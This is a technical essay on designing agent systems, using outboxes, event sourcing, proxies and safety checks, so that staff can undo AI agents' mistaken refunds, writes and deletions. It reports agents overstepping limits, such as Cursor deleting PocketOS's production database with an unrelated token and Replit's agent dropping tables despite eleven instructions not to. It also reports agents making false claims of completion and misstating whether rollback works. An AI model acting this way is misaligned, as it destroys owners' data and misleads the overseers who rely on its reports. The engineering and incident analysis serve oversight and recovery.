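A relay can find new messages by regularly querying the outbox table or by reading the database's internal transaction log. Querying works with any SQL database, but Richardson's *Pattern: Polling publisher* warns that it is hard to keep messages in order. For example, if message 8 commits before message 7, a relay that stores only the highest number it has sent will skip message 7. Reading the transaction log avoids this, but *Pattern: Transaction log tailing* notes that this approach requires database-specific code.

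The warehouse's database records the return only after a delay. In *Revisiting the Outbox Pattern*, Morling calls this eventual consistency, meaning that the two databases agree in the end but not at every moment. If staff notice in time that the agent marked the wrong jacket, they can delete the message before the relay sends it.

The outbox is worth the extra work for staff who want to undo an agent's deletions, although the programmer dimakorolev (2023) calls it "just a bad pattern". Developers have to add the outbox write to every piece of code that changes data, and the method works only for data in the same database as the outbox. Change data capture instead takes every change from the database's own log, so developers can't forget one. But the log often doesn't show whether a missing record was deleted by a user, removed by a cleanup job, or moved to a new identifier by the program.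 Staff need to know this to undo an agent's deletions.

### When the log is the main store

In an event-sourced shop, appending one event replaces the first pair of writes, because the event both changes the order's state and notifies other programs of the change. Richardson's *Pattern: Event sourcing* notes that saving one event is a single operation, so it can't half succeed. The log also serves as the outbox, and the sender that emails customers from the log is already a kind of relay.

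Projections stay in step the same way. In Kleppmann and colleagues' design, a database and a search index both read the log and apply its events in order. But either can fall behind, so a reader who consults both may see two different states.

arc42's *Transactional Outbox* describes event sourcing as "dissolving the dual write entirely". That is true for the shop's own data, but the payment service keeps separate records and shares no transaction with the shop's log. The refund is still two writes.

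Kleppmann and colleagues use separate request and outcome events for bank transfers. A customer's payment request goes into the log as an event with a unique identifier that records only an intention. A payment executor program reads the request, checks the balance, and, if it approves the payment, appends an outgoing payment event to the payer's log and an incoming payment event to the recipient's. Both events carry the request's identifier. If the executor crashes halfway, it processes the request again, makes the same decision, and may append the same events twice. Programs that read the logs recognise the identifier and ignore the copies.

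This recovery works only if the executor reaches the same decision every time. A language model may not do so, which means the shop's agent has to finish deciding before the request enters the log. After that, only ordinary code should handle the request.

### A refund through a payment service

The shop can use the same two kinds of event for the jacket:

```text
RefundRequested { refund: "R-77", order: 5120, amount: 80 }

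    the relay calls the payment service with R-77 as the idempotency key

RefundConfirmed { refund: "R-77" }
    or  RefundFailed { refund: "R-77", reason }
```

When the agent asks for the refund, `decide` checks the order and the program appends the request. The tool should return "refund requested" rather than "refunded", because the refund has not happened yet and the agent might tell the customer that it has. The relay then calls the payment service and appends the outcome.

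Until the outcome arrives, `decide` should count the £80 as already refunded. If the agent requests another £150 on the same £200 order, `decide` rejects the request because refunds would total £230. If the first refund fails, the £80 becomes available again.

Suppose the relay crashes and the log holds a RefundRequested event with no outcome. The relay may have crashed before calling the service, or after the service had paid the customer. The relay can narrow this down by appending a RefundAttempted event just before each call. If that event is missing, the relay never made the call, but if it is present, the service may or may not have made the refund.

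Staff who discover that the agent refunded the wrong item can then choose a repair from the latest event:

| Latest event for R-77 | Refund made? | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| RefundRequested | No | Append RefundCancelled, which tells the relay to skip it |
| RefundAttempted | Unknown | Find out before doing anything else |
| RefundConfirmed | Yes | Compensate, for example by asking the customer to pay again |
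| RefundFailed | No | None needed |

Staff might cancel the refund just as the relay is about to send it. If both append to the order's stream with the version they last read, the event store accepts only one append. If it rejects the relay's append, the relay doesn't call the service, and if it rejects the staff's, they learn that the refund may already be on its way.

### When the outcome is unknown

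A refund may have gone through even if the request timed out, so the relay should append RefundFailed only when the service has definitely refused the refund. If the relay recorded a timeout as a failure, `decide` would release the £80 and allow a second refund. Staff trying to undo the first refund would also wrongly conclude that there was nothing to reverse.

If the relay doesn't know whether a refund went through, it can query the service or repeat the request with the same key. Repeating is simpler if the refund was right, because the customer ends up with exactly one refund either way. If the refund was a mistake, repeating the request can cause the payment that staff want to prevent, so they should query first. They should repeat it only if the service can't look up refunds and they are prepared to recover the money afterwards.

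Keys also expire. Stripe may delete a key once it is at least 24 hours old, after which it treats a request with that key as new. If the shop's relay stops on Friday evening and restarts on Monday, repeating R-77 could refund the jacket twice. The relay should compare the age of RefundAttempted with the service's limit, and query the service if the key may have expired.

A definite failure needs different handling. According to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, once Stripe has begun to carry out a request, it stores the result under the key, even if the result is an error. Sending the key again returns the same error, so after fixing the problem the shop needs to send a new request with a new key. If Stripe rejected the request before starting, for example because of an invalid parameter, it stores nothing and the shop can reuse the key.

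Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, give a general rule for when a retry is safe:

```text
the key guarantees that a repeat has no new effect
    or
in every case that fits the evidence, the first attempt
has ended without an effect and cannot take effect later
```

They apply it to a timeout followed by a search that finds nothing. That evidence fits three situations, and the table gives the number of times the action ends up taking effect in each:

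| Choice | First attempt never ran | Still running | Finished but not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a different key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait, or leave it unresolved | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A retry with a different key is unsafe even when it happens to work, because the agent could not have known that the first attempt never ran.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether models follow the rule when the prompt explains the service's guarantees. GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the original key in all 40 trials. When the prompt also displayed an invalid key labelled "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the original key in only 10 of 40 trials, sent the invalid key in 11 and left the recovery unresolved in 19. When the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string" instead, Luna used the original key in 39 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra were correct in every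 trial.

The study used four simulated software tasks and labels the researchers chose, so it can't show how often an agent would encounter a misleading key in practice. But it supports giving the job to the relay, which reads R-77 from the log and never has to choose between keys.

### How far a query can help

Checking before retrying usually reduces duplicates. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, added a wrapper that checks the outside system before allowing a retry. The agent made far fewer duplicate changes and still completed most tasks. They tested one model on two tasks.

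The check is only as reliable as the service's answer. Among services that accepted no key, strong models in Li's tests duplicated 28% of changes that they could look up immediately and 31% of those that appeared after a delay. They duplicated 13% of changes that they had no way to look up, because they usually asked a human operator instead. An unreliable query can therefore do more harm than no query if the agent trusts the result.

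Telling a model that its changes will be checked can have the same effect. Li added a layer that told the model it would verify each change before an identical retry, but the layer couldn't see requests still in progress either. When there were such requests, adding the layer lowered the share of runs in which GPT-6 Sol asked the operator from 12% to 3%, and raised its duplicate rate from 50% to 71%.

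Developers should also check whether their networking library retries automatically after a timeout. Many libraries do this before reporting an error to the relay or the agent. When Li simulated these retries, the share of runs with exactly the right changes fell from 72% to 50%. The shop can turn the retries off or make sure each one carries the original key.

If the shop charges the customer £80 to reverse a mistaken refund, the reply to that charge can get lost too, so the charge needs its own request event, key and outcome event.

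### Planning a recovery from incomplete evidence

A real task often has several steps, and the outcome of only one may be uncertain. In *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (October 2026), Zhu, Chen and colleagues built a controller for such cases. It chooses whether to query a service, send a request, wait, compensate, or hand the task to a person.

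The controller starts with a list of every state the outside systems could be in. After each action, it removes the states that would have produced a different response. A safety check then blocks any action that could cause a duplicate, an unauthorised change or other harm in even one remaining state, however unlikely that state is. The controller declares the task complete only if the goal holds in every remaining state and will still hold after any pending requests finish.

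In the jacket example, suppose the payment service doesn't accept keys, the refund request times out, and a query finds no refund. If completed refunds appear immediately, the query shows that the service has not yet completed this one. The safety check still blocks a second request because the first may still be in progress. If the service guarantees that every request finishes within two minutes, the controller can wait that long, query again, and send a new request if there is still no refund.

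In the first study, Zhu and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios, which covered 37 possible hidden situations. They compared a planner that looks several steps ahead with three simpler methods. All four used the same safety check:

| Method | Completed safely | Simulated fees | Computing time for decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check and wait first | 28 of 37 | 191 | 0.13 seconds |
| Fixed rules based on what the service supports | 28 of 37 | 192 | 0.14 seconds |
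| Best next step | 28 of 37 | 195 | 0.13 seconds |
| Planning ahead | 28 of 37 | 188 | 9.53 seconds |

Planning ahead saved a few units of fees but completed no more tasks than the fixed rules. A shop could probably start with fixed rules, which are also easier for staff to read and check.

The other nine situations came from five scenarios that no method could complete. In one, the controller could not query the service. In the others, a change might arrive after the deadline, a duplicate might already exist, permission expired before the change took effect, or the budget was too small. The controller handed six of the nine situations to a person. Zhu and colleagues recommend that such a handover should include each request, its known effects, the remaining possibilities, the unfinished steps and the actions still allowed. The shop can take much of this information from its request and outcome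 events.

In the second study, language models proposed each action and the safety check decided whether to allow it. Two small models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, each worked through 29 of the situations twice, with the same evidence both times. The second version of the prompt also included the planner's recommended next step.

| | Evidence only | Evidence and advice |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 9 of 58 | 30 of 58 |
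| Actions proposed | 399 | 272 |
| Unsafe proposals blocked | 317 | 123 |
| False claims of completion | 218 | 76 |

The advice led to 21 more completions and prevented none. The difference was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0078), but all of it came from 8 of the 19 scenarios. In the other 11, the models completed 9 of 30 with or without advice. Zhu and colleagues did not test advice from the fixed rules, which might have helped just as much, since those rules had matched the planner in the first study.

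The blocked proposals support the safety check more strongly than they support the planner. Without advice, most of the models' proposals were unsafe, even though the prompt contained the evidence. With advice, the check still blocked 123 proposals. An agent that sent its requests straight to a payment service would have had no such check.

These results come from simulations that gave the controller far more information than a real shop would have. The controller had a list of every possible outcome, including the outcomes of later attempts. If a real service did something that wasn't on the list, the safety check could approve a harmful action. Zhu and colleagues had also used the same scenarios while developing the planner, and held back only particular hidden situations for testing the models.

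A shop can't write such a list unless the service documents how it behaves. Li recommends that every tool that changes something accept an idempotency key, offer a way to look up the result, and state how long a request can stay in progress and how soon its effects become visible. Developers can check for these before letting an agent make refunds through a service. If the service offers none of them, the relay should send each refund once and pass any timeout to a person.

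## Actions the log never records

A program can rebuild its state from a log only if an event initiates every change, as Fowler requires in *Event Sourcing*. An agent can break this condition without causing an error. Suppose the shop's log holds only the first grant, so the customer has 100 in credit. Staff tell the agent to grant 50 more. Instead of calling the credit tool, the agent uses its write access to the shop's database to enter 600 in the table of displayed balances.

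The customer then tries to spend 120. What happens depends on which balance the program checks:

| | Program checks the log | Program checks the displayed balance |
|---|---|---|
| Balance it finds | 100 | 600 |
| Purchase of 120 | Refused | Accepted |
| Events in the log | Grant of 100 | Grant of 100, purchase of 120 |
| Displayed balance | 600 | 480 |
| Balance after a rebuild | 100 | −20 |

In the first case, the customer sees 600 on the screen but can't spend 120, and no event in the log accounts for the 600. In the second, the log contains a purchase that the shop's rule forbids, and staff who found it would probably look for a bug in `decide`. In both cases, the rebuild erases the 600 and leaves no record of it.

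A smaller purchase hides the problem better. If the customer spends 80, both checks accept it, and a rebuild gives an unremarkable 20.

The rebuild undoes the agent's write, even if nobody knows the write happened. The other kinds of undo don't work, because a compensating event of 500 would take the log's balance from 100 to −400, and a retroactive correction has no faulty event to leave out. If the customer was owed the 50, staff have to grant it as a new event. If the program accepted the purchase of 120, they also have to decide who pays for the goods.

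### Changes to the event store

Direct writes to the event store are more serious, because the shop computes everything else from the store. In the mildest case, an agent appends "Credit granted: 500" without going through `decide`. The event may lack metadata, such as the instruction's number, but staff can still compensate for it or replay the log without it.

If the agent instead changes the 100 in event 1 to 600, the displayed balance stays at 100 until the next rebuild carries the mistake over and raises it to 600. To reverse the edit, the shop needs a copy of the original event from a backup or from another program that read it before the change. An old snapshot would give the right total, but in a longer stream it wouldn't show which event had changed.

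Deleting an event from the middle of a stream leaves a gap in the position numbers, which a program can look for. But if the store numbers each new event from the highest position it holds, deleting the latest event leaves no gap, because the next event gets the same number. A projection that had already processed the deleted event would then skip the new one.

An agent could also delete the whole event store. The shop could keep trading from the balances in its projections, much as if it had closed the books that day, but it could no longer replay anything from before the deletion.

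### Files and shell commands

Coding agents often work through a shell, a program that runs typed commands. An agent's log may store each command and its printed output but lack the data needed to undo them. For example, a command to delete the folder `notes` contains the folder's name but none of the text in its files, so replaying the log can't bring the files back.

A logged command may not show which files it removed. A Windows junction, for example, is a folder that leads to another folder, so a command aimed at one place can delete files in another. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports one such loss.

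An owner can get deleted files back only if a copy exists. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, William Baude of the University of Chicago asked Claude to update page numbers in old lecture notes, and it deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus. He later recovered them through the storage service Dropbox. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that a television company lost a finished season and months of work. A log of the commands would have been of little use in either case.

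An agent's software can save copies of the local state itself. *Planarian* (2026) proposes managing an agent's local and remote state together. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the design as taking a snapshot of the local state and recording a compensating action for each remote change. The snapshot works even for commands that no developer anticipated, because restoring it doesn't require knowing what the command did. A remote change can be undone only if a compensating action exists and succeeds.

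### Changes in another company's service

The shop's relay makes a refund only after the log contains a request for it. But an agent that also has a web browser could log in to the payment company's website and refund £80 there. The customer would get the money, but the order's stream would contain no refund, so `decide` would still allow a further £200 in refunds on a £200 order.

Rebuilding the shop's state from the log doesn't help, because the rebuilt order is missing the refund too. Staff first have to find the payment and append an event for it. `decide` then counts the £80 correctly, and staff can ask the customer to pay it back.

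*Always-On Agents* makes the same point about rollback in general. When the agent acts, the software has to record a handle, which is whatever a later repair needs to find the effect. For the refund, the handle would be the payment company's reference number. Without it, staff have to search the payment company's records for refunds that match no event.

### Events that keep the value and lose the purpose

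Some logs record every change in one general form:

```text
RecordUpdated { account: 71, old balance: 480, new balance: 30 }
```

This log is complete in Fowler's sense, and rebuilding from it gives the right balance. But the event could describe a correction of 450, a purchase or the expiry of a gift. Dudycz similarly complains that in ordinary databases a bug and a deliberate correction look the same, because each is just a number in a column.

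The shop can still return to an earlier state or reverse the latest change, since the log holds every past balance. Compensation also requires knowing why the balance changed. Reversing a purchase means taking the goods back and correcting the sales report, while reversing a correction would restore the original mistake.

Retroactive correction also fails, as it did with "Balance set to 480". If the agent's update changes the balance from 100 to 600 and a later update changes it from 600 to 480, replaying the log without the first still gives 480. A program could instead apply the difference of −120 and get −20, but this assumes that the second change didn't depend on the first. That is true of a purchase but not of a 10% bonus, which is calculated from the balance.

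### Disclosed information

Suppose a shop's agent emails one customer's purchase history to another. Deleting the message from the shop's outbox doesn't remove it from the recipient's inbox or make the recipient forget it. *MMLA* (2026), which proposes a design for systems that learn from stored memories, lists disclosures, transactions and human decisions as effects that rollback can't automatically undo.

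If a shop's AI agent sends out a customer's history, the shop may not know whose it was, because an ordinary event log doesn't record what an agent reads. Storing tool results would at least let the shop identify the affected customer.

The owner of an exposed password or access key can replace it, which stops anyone from using the old one but doesn't reverse what somebody has already done with it. An exposed home address can't be replaced in this way. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, counted 22 incidents in which AI systems exposed data or secrets, including one in which Claude Code displayed secret keys in a terminal despite explicit instructions not to.

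### Why agents act outside the model

A conventional program can send only the commands its developers wrote, and in an event-sourced system the developers also define the events that follow. *Planarian* contrasts such a program with an agent, which writes its own commands and runs them without human review.

Suppose a customer has opened two accounts by mistake and wants to combine the credit. The shop has no command for merging accounts, so its website can't merge them. An agent with a database connection can add the two balances, delete the second row and tell the customer the accounts are merged. The log still contains two accounts, and the next time the database is rebuilt from it, the second one comes back.

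People improvise in the same way. Dudycz once saw a hotel checkout get stuck on a blocked financial account, which held up the entire night audit. The staff could do nothing until developers changed the data or the code. He warns that if an application offers no way to correct a mistake, someone will eventually fix it late at night by updating the database directly.

Agents add to this problem because they carry out small tasks with broad access. The Japanese technology site @IT, in *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」* (2026), explains that a coding agent runs with its user's file permissions and inherits the user's cloud credentials and database connections. An engineer at Amazon Web Services asked Kiro, the company's coding agent, to fix a minor bug in a cost-tracking tool. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the production environment, which took the tool down for 13 hours in one Chinese region.

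Replit, an online coding service, has an agent that made a similar choice in July 2025. Its user, Jason Lemkin, had told it 11 times not to change anything. @IT reports that the agent judged re-creating the database tables to be the cleanest fix, and destroyed more than 1,200 records. An application's events describe things like customers and bookings, and developers seldom define an event for the deletion of the tables that store this data.

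Halamish and Tokarev found 137 publicly reported cases in which AI systems damaged real systems, lost money or took unauthorised actions. They count 65 of these as deletions in their text but 69 in their chart. In almost all the deletions, a coding agent had access to a shell or a code repository and could run destructive commands without confirmation. The study supports the link between general-purpose tools and deletion. It can't show that agents cause unrecorded changes more often than employees or ordinary scripts do, because it has no comparable figures for either.

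### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion of PocketOS's production database to 24 April 2026. Crane, the company's founder, published an account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Abdelwahab, an employee of its hosting company, Railway, published one in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

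The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. While working in PocketOS's staging environment, which is separate from the live system, it ran into a credentials problem and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a single request. Nine seconds later, the live database was gone. The latest backup that Crane could restore was three months old.

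When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It wrote this afterward, so the explanation is weak evidence of what led to the deletion. The request is better evidence, and both accounts include the same request.

PocketOS's own program played no part in the deletion. If the company had used event sourcing for its bookings, which neither account mentions, the program would have appended nothing when the volume disappeared. The log's value would have depended on where PocketOS kept it:

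| Location of the event log | What PocketOS could have rebuilt |
|---|---|
| The deleted volume | Nothing |
| Another volume that the same token could delete | Every recorded booking, because the agent deleted only one volume |
| Another provider, with separate credentials | Every booking that had reached the copy |

If the log had survived, PocketOS could have used the three-month-old backup as a snapshot, provided its developers had recorded which point in the log the backup corresponded to. A compensating event would not have helped, because the bookings themselves were correct. There was also no faulty event to leave out of a replay.

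The log would not have restored anything the events didn't describe, such as database settings or changes staff had made directly. Restoring data from it would also have taken time, and on Saturday morning customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of them.

Crane spent that day helping these companies reconstruct bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and confirmation emails, partial records that had survived because they were outside the database. The restored backup also lacked customers who had joined in the past three months, but they still existed in Stripe, which went on billing them. Replaying the missing three months of events would have brought their accounts back.

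Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware quotes Crane's 27 April post reporting this, and 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* says that both companies confirmed it. According to Abdelwahab, anyone who deleted a volume on Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the older route the agent used deleted it immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that route. It also keeps separate offsite backups in case of disasters.

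PocketOS therefore depended on copies that it couldn't see or restore itself, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Crane still didn't know whether recovery was possible. The late recovery may also have created more work, because any booking that a rental company had re-entered by hand could now exist twice.

Recovery should be tested, because an agent can be wrong about whether it will work. Fortune (2025) reports that after the Replit deletion, the agent told Lemkin a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data anyway. According to Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, its rollback also covers the conversation with the AI, so anyone investigating a deletion should save a copy of that conversation before rolling back.

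### Comparing the log with the live state

The shop can look for unrecorded changes by rebuilding its balances and comparing them with the live ones:

1. Copy the live table, along with the position of the last event it includes.
2. Rebuild the balances to that position in a separate table, starting from the first event.
3. Compare the two tables account by account.
4. Investigate the differences before replacing anything.

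Both tables have to stop at the same position, or an ordinary purchase that the live table hasn't processed yet will look like an error. The rebuild starts from the first event because a snapshot might contain the mistake staff are looking for. The copy from step 1 matters most if the agent wrote 600 over a balance of 100, since it may be the only evidence of the 600.

Dos Santos Filho's ESAA includes a command, `esaa verify`, that replays the log and checks the result with a hash. Comparing two hashes is quick, but a mismatch shows only that the states differ, not where. With thousands of accounts, the shop would still need the third step to find out which ones differ.

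A difference of 500 could come from a direct write, but also from a bug, an edited event or a crash between a change and its event. The pattern gives some clues:

| What staff find | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| One account differs, by a round amount | A direct write |
| Every account that received a month-end bonus differs | Faulty or changed code |
| The tables match when the program uses last month's `apply` | A change to `apply` |
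| The tables match when the program uses a backup of the log | An edited or deleted event |

The database's internal transaction log may show which login wrote the 600 and when, and staff can then look for an agent tool call at that time. This works better if the agent has its own login, because its write looks like one of the shop program's if the two share a login.

Once staff know the cause, they can append an event such as "Displayed balance overwritten: 600, should be 100". `apply` ignores this event, so the balance doesn't change, but the log now keeps a record of the wrong balance that a rebuild would otherwise erase. Staff can then look for decisions that relied on the 600, such as an offer of the premium membership.

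When two records disagree, the difference alone does not show which is right. Confusion over this helped destroy an online course platform in February 2026. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a state file listing what it manages. He had moved to a new computer and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to create it again.

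Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to delete the duplicates. He then copied over the old state file, and the agent put it in place of the new one without his noticing. The agent then told Terraform to destroy everything listed in that file, which included the live platform. This also deleted the database and its visible snapshots. Fortune (2026) likewise traces the deletion to a setup mistake on the new laptop, which caused the software to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. Amazon found a hidden snapshot and restored it 24 hours later.

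An automatic repair in the shop could do similar damage. If the event store had lost a week of events, a program that always treated the log as correct would overwrite thousands of accurate balances with wrong ones.

### What the comparison misses

A nightly comparison misses differences that disappear before it runs. Suppose the agent writes a balance of 600 at 10:00 and offers the customer a membership at 11:00. At 14:00 the customer spends 80, and the projection recomputes the balance from the stream and stores 20. The two tables match that night, even though the membership offer is still open.

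The comparison also fails if somebody changes the log and the shop then rebuilds from it, because both tables contain the same error. The shop can detect such changes by computing a hash each day of all events up to a given position and storing it elsewhere. If a later hash of the same events differs, someone has altered the log. The shop still needs a copy of the events to restore the original, because it can't recover them from the hash.

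Effects outside the two tables need separate checks. The shop can compare its refund events with the payment company's list, which would reveal the £80 refund that the agent made through the website. It can compare files with a backup. It can't check for disclosures this way unless it recorded what the agent read and sent.

Testing a backup can show that it restores without showing that its data is correct. After his database was restored, Grigorev set up a nightly job that restores the latest backup to a new database and counts the rows in one table. The job wouldn't detect a balance of 600 that should be 100, because the number of rows would be the same.

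Some damage done by agents passes all these checks. Halamish and Tokarev class 23 of their cases as hidden failures, such as agents inventing records or silently reversing people's work. They expect public reports to undercount cases that leave no trace. If the shop's agent uses the proper command to record the return of a jacket that never came back, staff will find the mistake only when they count the jackets.

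## Event-sourced tools or a log added afterwards

A company that wants to undo its agents' mistakes can build event sourcing into the systems they use, or it can keep those systems and add a log around them. The argument for requiring event sourcing goes like this:

1. Undoing an agent's actions takes a complete log of them.
2. A log is complete only if every change goes through a single write path, one piece of code that records each change as it makes it.
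3. A single write path is hard to add to a system that already has several.
4. So a company should build event sourcing into a system before it lets an agent change anything there.

Premise 1 is too strong, because a saved value is enough to undo some mistakes. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) saved the old value of a row in a small database before changing it, then restored it with a single update. The shop needs a complete log for larger jobs, such as finding every account an agent got wrong or recomputing balances without a faulty grant.

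Even a complete log may not be enough to restore a state exactly. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for doing so: somebody recorded the state in full, whoever performs the undo already has the authority to write it back, and nobody outside the system has seen or acted on the change. The shop's log meets the first condition for the grant of 500, but the email to the customer breaks the third.

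Premise 2 is true only of logs that have to explain changes. A database's own transaction log records writes from every program, so it can be complete with any number of write paths, but it records values and not the reasons for them. Event sourcing doesn't enforce a single path either. The agent was able to type 600 into the shop's table of balances because it had a database login, and only a change to its permissions would have stopped it.

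Fowler's claim is narrower than premise 3, which is usually credited to him. In *Event Sourcing*, he says the patterns Retroactive Event and Parallel Model (which computes alternative histories) are "very hard to retrofit" onto a system built without event sourcing. He concludes that a team likely to need either pattern should build event sourcing at the start. Microsoft's *Event sourcing* comes closer to the premise, warning that migrating to or from event sourcing has a high cost.

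That cost depends on how much of the system the company converts. Dilger, the consultant who spoke on Software Engineering Radio, advises owners of old systems to start with one small process and build it as a separate service. The shop could do this for customer credit and leave its orders and product pages unchanged.

### Costs and exceptions

Microsoft says the complexity of event sourcing "isn't justified for most systems", and advises against it for small or simple domains and where views must always be up to date. Dilger, who sells training in event sourcing, says that most of the industry agrees, but he would use it by default. He says he needed almost two years to unlearn his old habits, and that many companies tell him they tried event sourcing and failed. He blames these failures on misuse, such as storing events in Kafka, which he considers unsuitable. He may be right, but if every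 failure is put down to misuse, failures can't be evidence against the method.

Dudycz, who generally favours event sourcing, describes a system that mostly held simple reference data but sent every change between programs as an event. The amount of repetitive code was "enormous", and he thinks copying the data might have been enough. He also sees little reason to switch if a team's current approach works, and warns against event sourcing for teams that lack the experience.

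Agents have changed some developers' minds about event sourcing. Smits, in *Event stream and source everything*, writes that he used to advise caution because event formats change, projections need maintenance, and storage grows. He now calls these drawbacks features. The growing log, for example, becomes a full record of every AI decision. But the shop would still have to pay developers to write converters and maintain projections.

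Smits also claims that event sourcing is the only data model that makes it safe for AI to write data, but he reports no test of this. An agent that can only append events can still append a mistaken grant of 500, which the customer can spend before anyone notices. Smits says that events capture why something changed, but his example, a change of email address, records only the new address, who changed it and when.

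Event sourcing is hard to justify when mistakes are easy to fix. If an agent muddles the staff's lunch rota, somebody can restore last night's backup and re-enter the day's changes. The shop also cannot require its payment company to use event sourcing.

Developers also have to model reversals, whether a company chooses event sourcing or a log added afterwards. The system that recorded "TruckLeft" for the wrong truck had a well-formed event but no way to correct it.

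### ESAA: one write path for coding agents

ESAA, in which dos Santos Filho limits coding agents to stating their intentions, takes the idea of a single write path seriously. For each message from an agent, an ordinary program called the orchestrator takes five steps:

1. It checks the message against a fixed format and a contract that lists the actions allowed for that type of task.
2. It applies the file changes.
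3. It appends events to the log.
4. It recomputes the project's task list from the log.
5. It replays the log and compares a hash of the result with the stored one.

Dos Santos Filho also says that ESAA records an event before any irreversible effect. But in the sequence above, ESAA changes files before it records the event, so a crash between steps 2 and 3 would leave a changed file with no event. ESAA therefore also has the dual-write problem, even though it is designed around a log.

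He tried ESAA on two projects. The first, a website landing page, had 9 tasks and 49 events. The second was a clinical dashboard with live transcription, on which four agents worked concurrently and produced 86 events in about 15 hours. According to the paper's abstract, both runs ended in success, but 19 of the dashboard's 50 planned tasks were unfinished at the time of analysis.

The second log has only 30 completion events for the 31 finished tasks. The hash check passed, so one task may already have been finished when the log began.

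A passing check provides little information about the code the agents wrote. The hash covers the project's details, the tasks and their indexes, and each task includes the names of its files but not their contents. If somebody rewrote a finished file through a shell, the task would still count as done and the hash would still match.

The second project's log also contains less than the first one's. Dos Santos Filho cut the number of event types from 15 to 5 and dropped the event for writing a file, because a reader can infer a write when an agent claims and then completes a task. But the reader can't tell what the write changed, because the published completion events give the time, the task, the agent and the acceptance results, such as "Rules documented", but none of the code. Staff could replay these events to recover the task list, but they would need Git or a backup to recover an earlier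 version of a file. The original 15 types include one for the agent's proposed changes, which would be a better basis for undo.

Neither project tested a reversal. ESAA never reopens a finished task. If somebody finds a defect, the orchestrator can create a new task to fix it. Undo therefore works by compensation, and an agent has to work out the repair.

Dos Santos Filho estimates that the message format adds 200 to 500 tokens each time an agent runs, and the second log took up about 15 KB. This suggests that agents can work through a single write path with little overhead, at least in small projects.

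### A proxy with paired reversals

A company can instead put a proxy between an agent and its existing tools. The proxy logs every call, and each tool that changes something is paired with a way to reverse the change. Perera and colleagues built RAC with a similar design, but it looks for the reversing call after something has gone wrong, when the information needed may no longer exist.

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, prepare the reversal before each change. Every tool has three parts:

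```text
prepare:  save whatever the reversal will need
exec:     make the change
reverse:  restore the state from before exec
```

For example, before a tool deletes a database, `prepare` saves a copy of the database's structure and rows. This copy contains everything needed to reverse the deletion, so the process doesn't use event sourcing.

Restoring an old state can erase later changes, so CoAgent reverses those first, starting with the latest. It can do this only for changes that went through the proxy. Suppose the shop's credit tool worked this way and, after the grant of 500, the customer spent 120 on the website, bypassing the proxy. CoAgent would restore the earlier balance of 100, erasing the charge of 120, and the customer would keep the goods for free.

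Lyu and colleagues designed CoAgent for several agents changing the same system at once. It uses reversals to fix changes made in the wrong order. It deletes the saved data as soon as an agent's session commits, so a company that wants to undo a mistake the next morning would have to keep that data longer.

CoAgent labels tools that send email or make payments as unrecoverable and delays calls to them until every agent earlier in a fixed order has committed. This prevents an agent from paying based on information that another agent is about to change, but it doesn't catch a payment of the wrong amount.

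The proxy doesn't accept ordinary shell commands because it can't determine what they will read or change. If an agent needs something that no tool offers, it sends a request, or the command it wants to run, to a second agent called the ToolSmith. The ToolSmith can inspect the target system but not change it, and it writes a new tool that includes `prepare` and `reverse`.

Lyu and colleagues tested this on 71 tasks in diagnosing and repairing applications on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across groups of computers. They started with no tools and ended with 25, half of which existed after the first 13 tasks. All 12 tools that changed something had an executable reversal.

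| | Plain shell | CoAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 45 of 71 | 63 of 71 |
| Total time | 6,118 seconds | 4,910 seconds |
| Total cost | $0.75 | $0.64 |

The ToolSmith added reversals to a system that had none, which weakens the claim that a company must plan for undo from the start. However, the test measured how many tasks the agents completed, not how accurately the reversals restored the cluster after a mistake. A language model wrote those reversals, so a company should test each one before relying on it.

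A proxy can also miss much of what an agent reads. Lyu and colleagues cite work on another system, S-Bus, which reconstructs agents' reads from their web traffic. That work found that 74% of reads in a set of programming tasks didn't appear in the traffic. Without those reads, staff can't list every later decision that relied on a mistake.

### Cordon: holding effects until the task ends

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) aims to leave less to undo. While an agent works, Cordon puts the agent's file changes in a separate copy that only the agent can see. Messages and requests to other services wait in an outbox. When the agent finishes its task, Cordon checks all of these effects together and either releases or discards them.

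Checking the whole task can reveal problems that no single step shows. In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and prepares a message for the team's Slack channel. Each step looks reasonable, but the summary may contain the secret in a different form. Cordon records which earlier results the agent used to produce each new one, so it can trace the message back to the key and block it.

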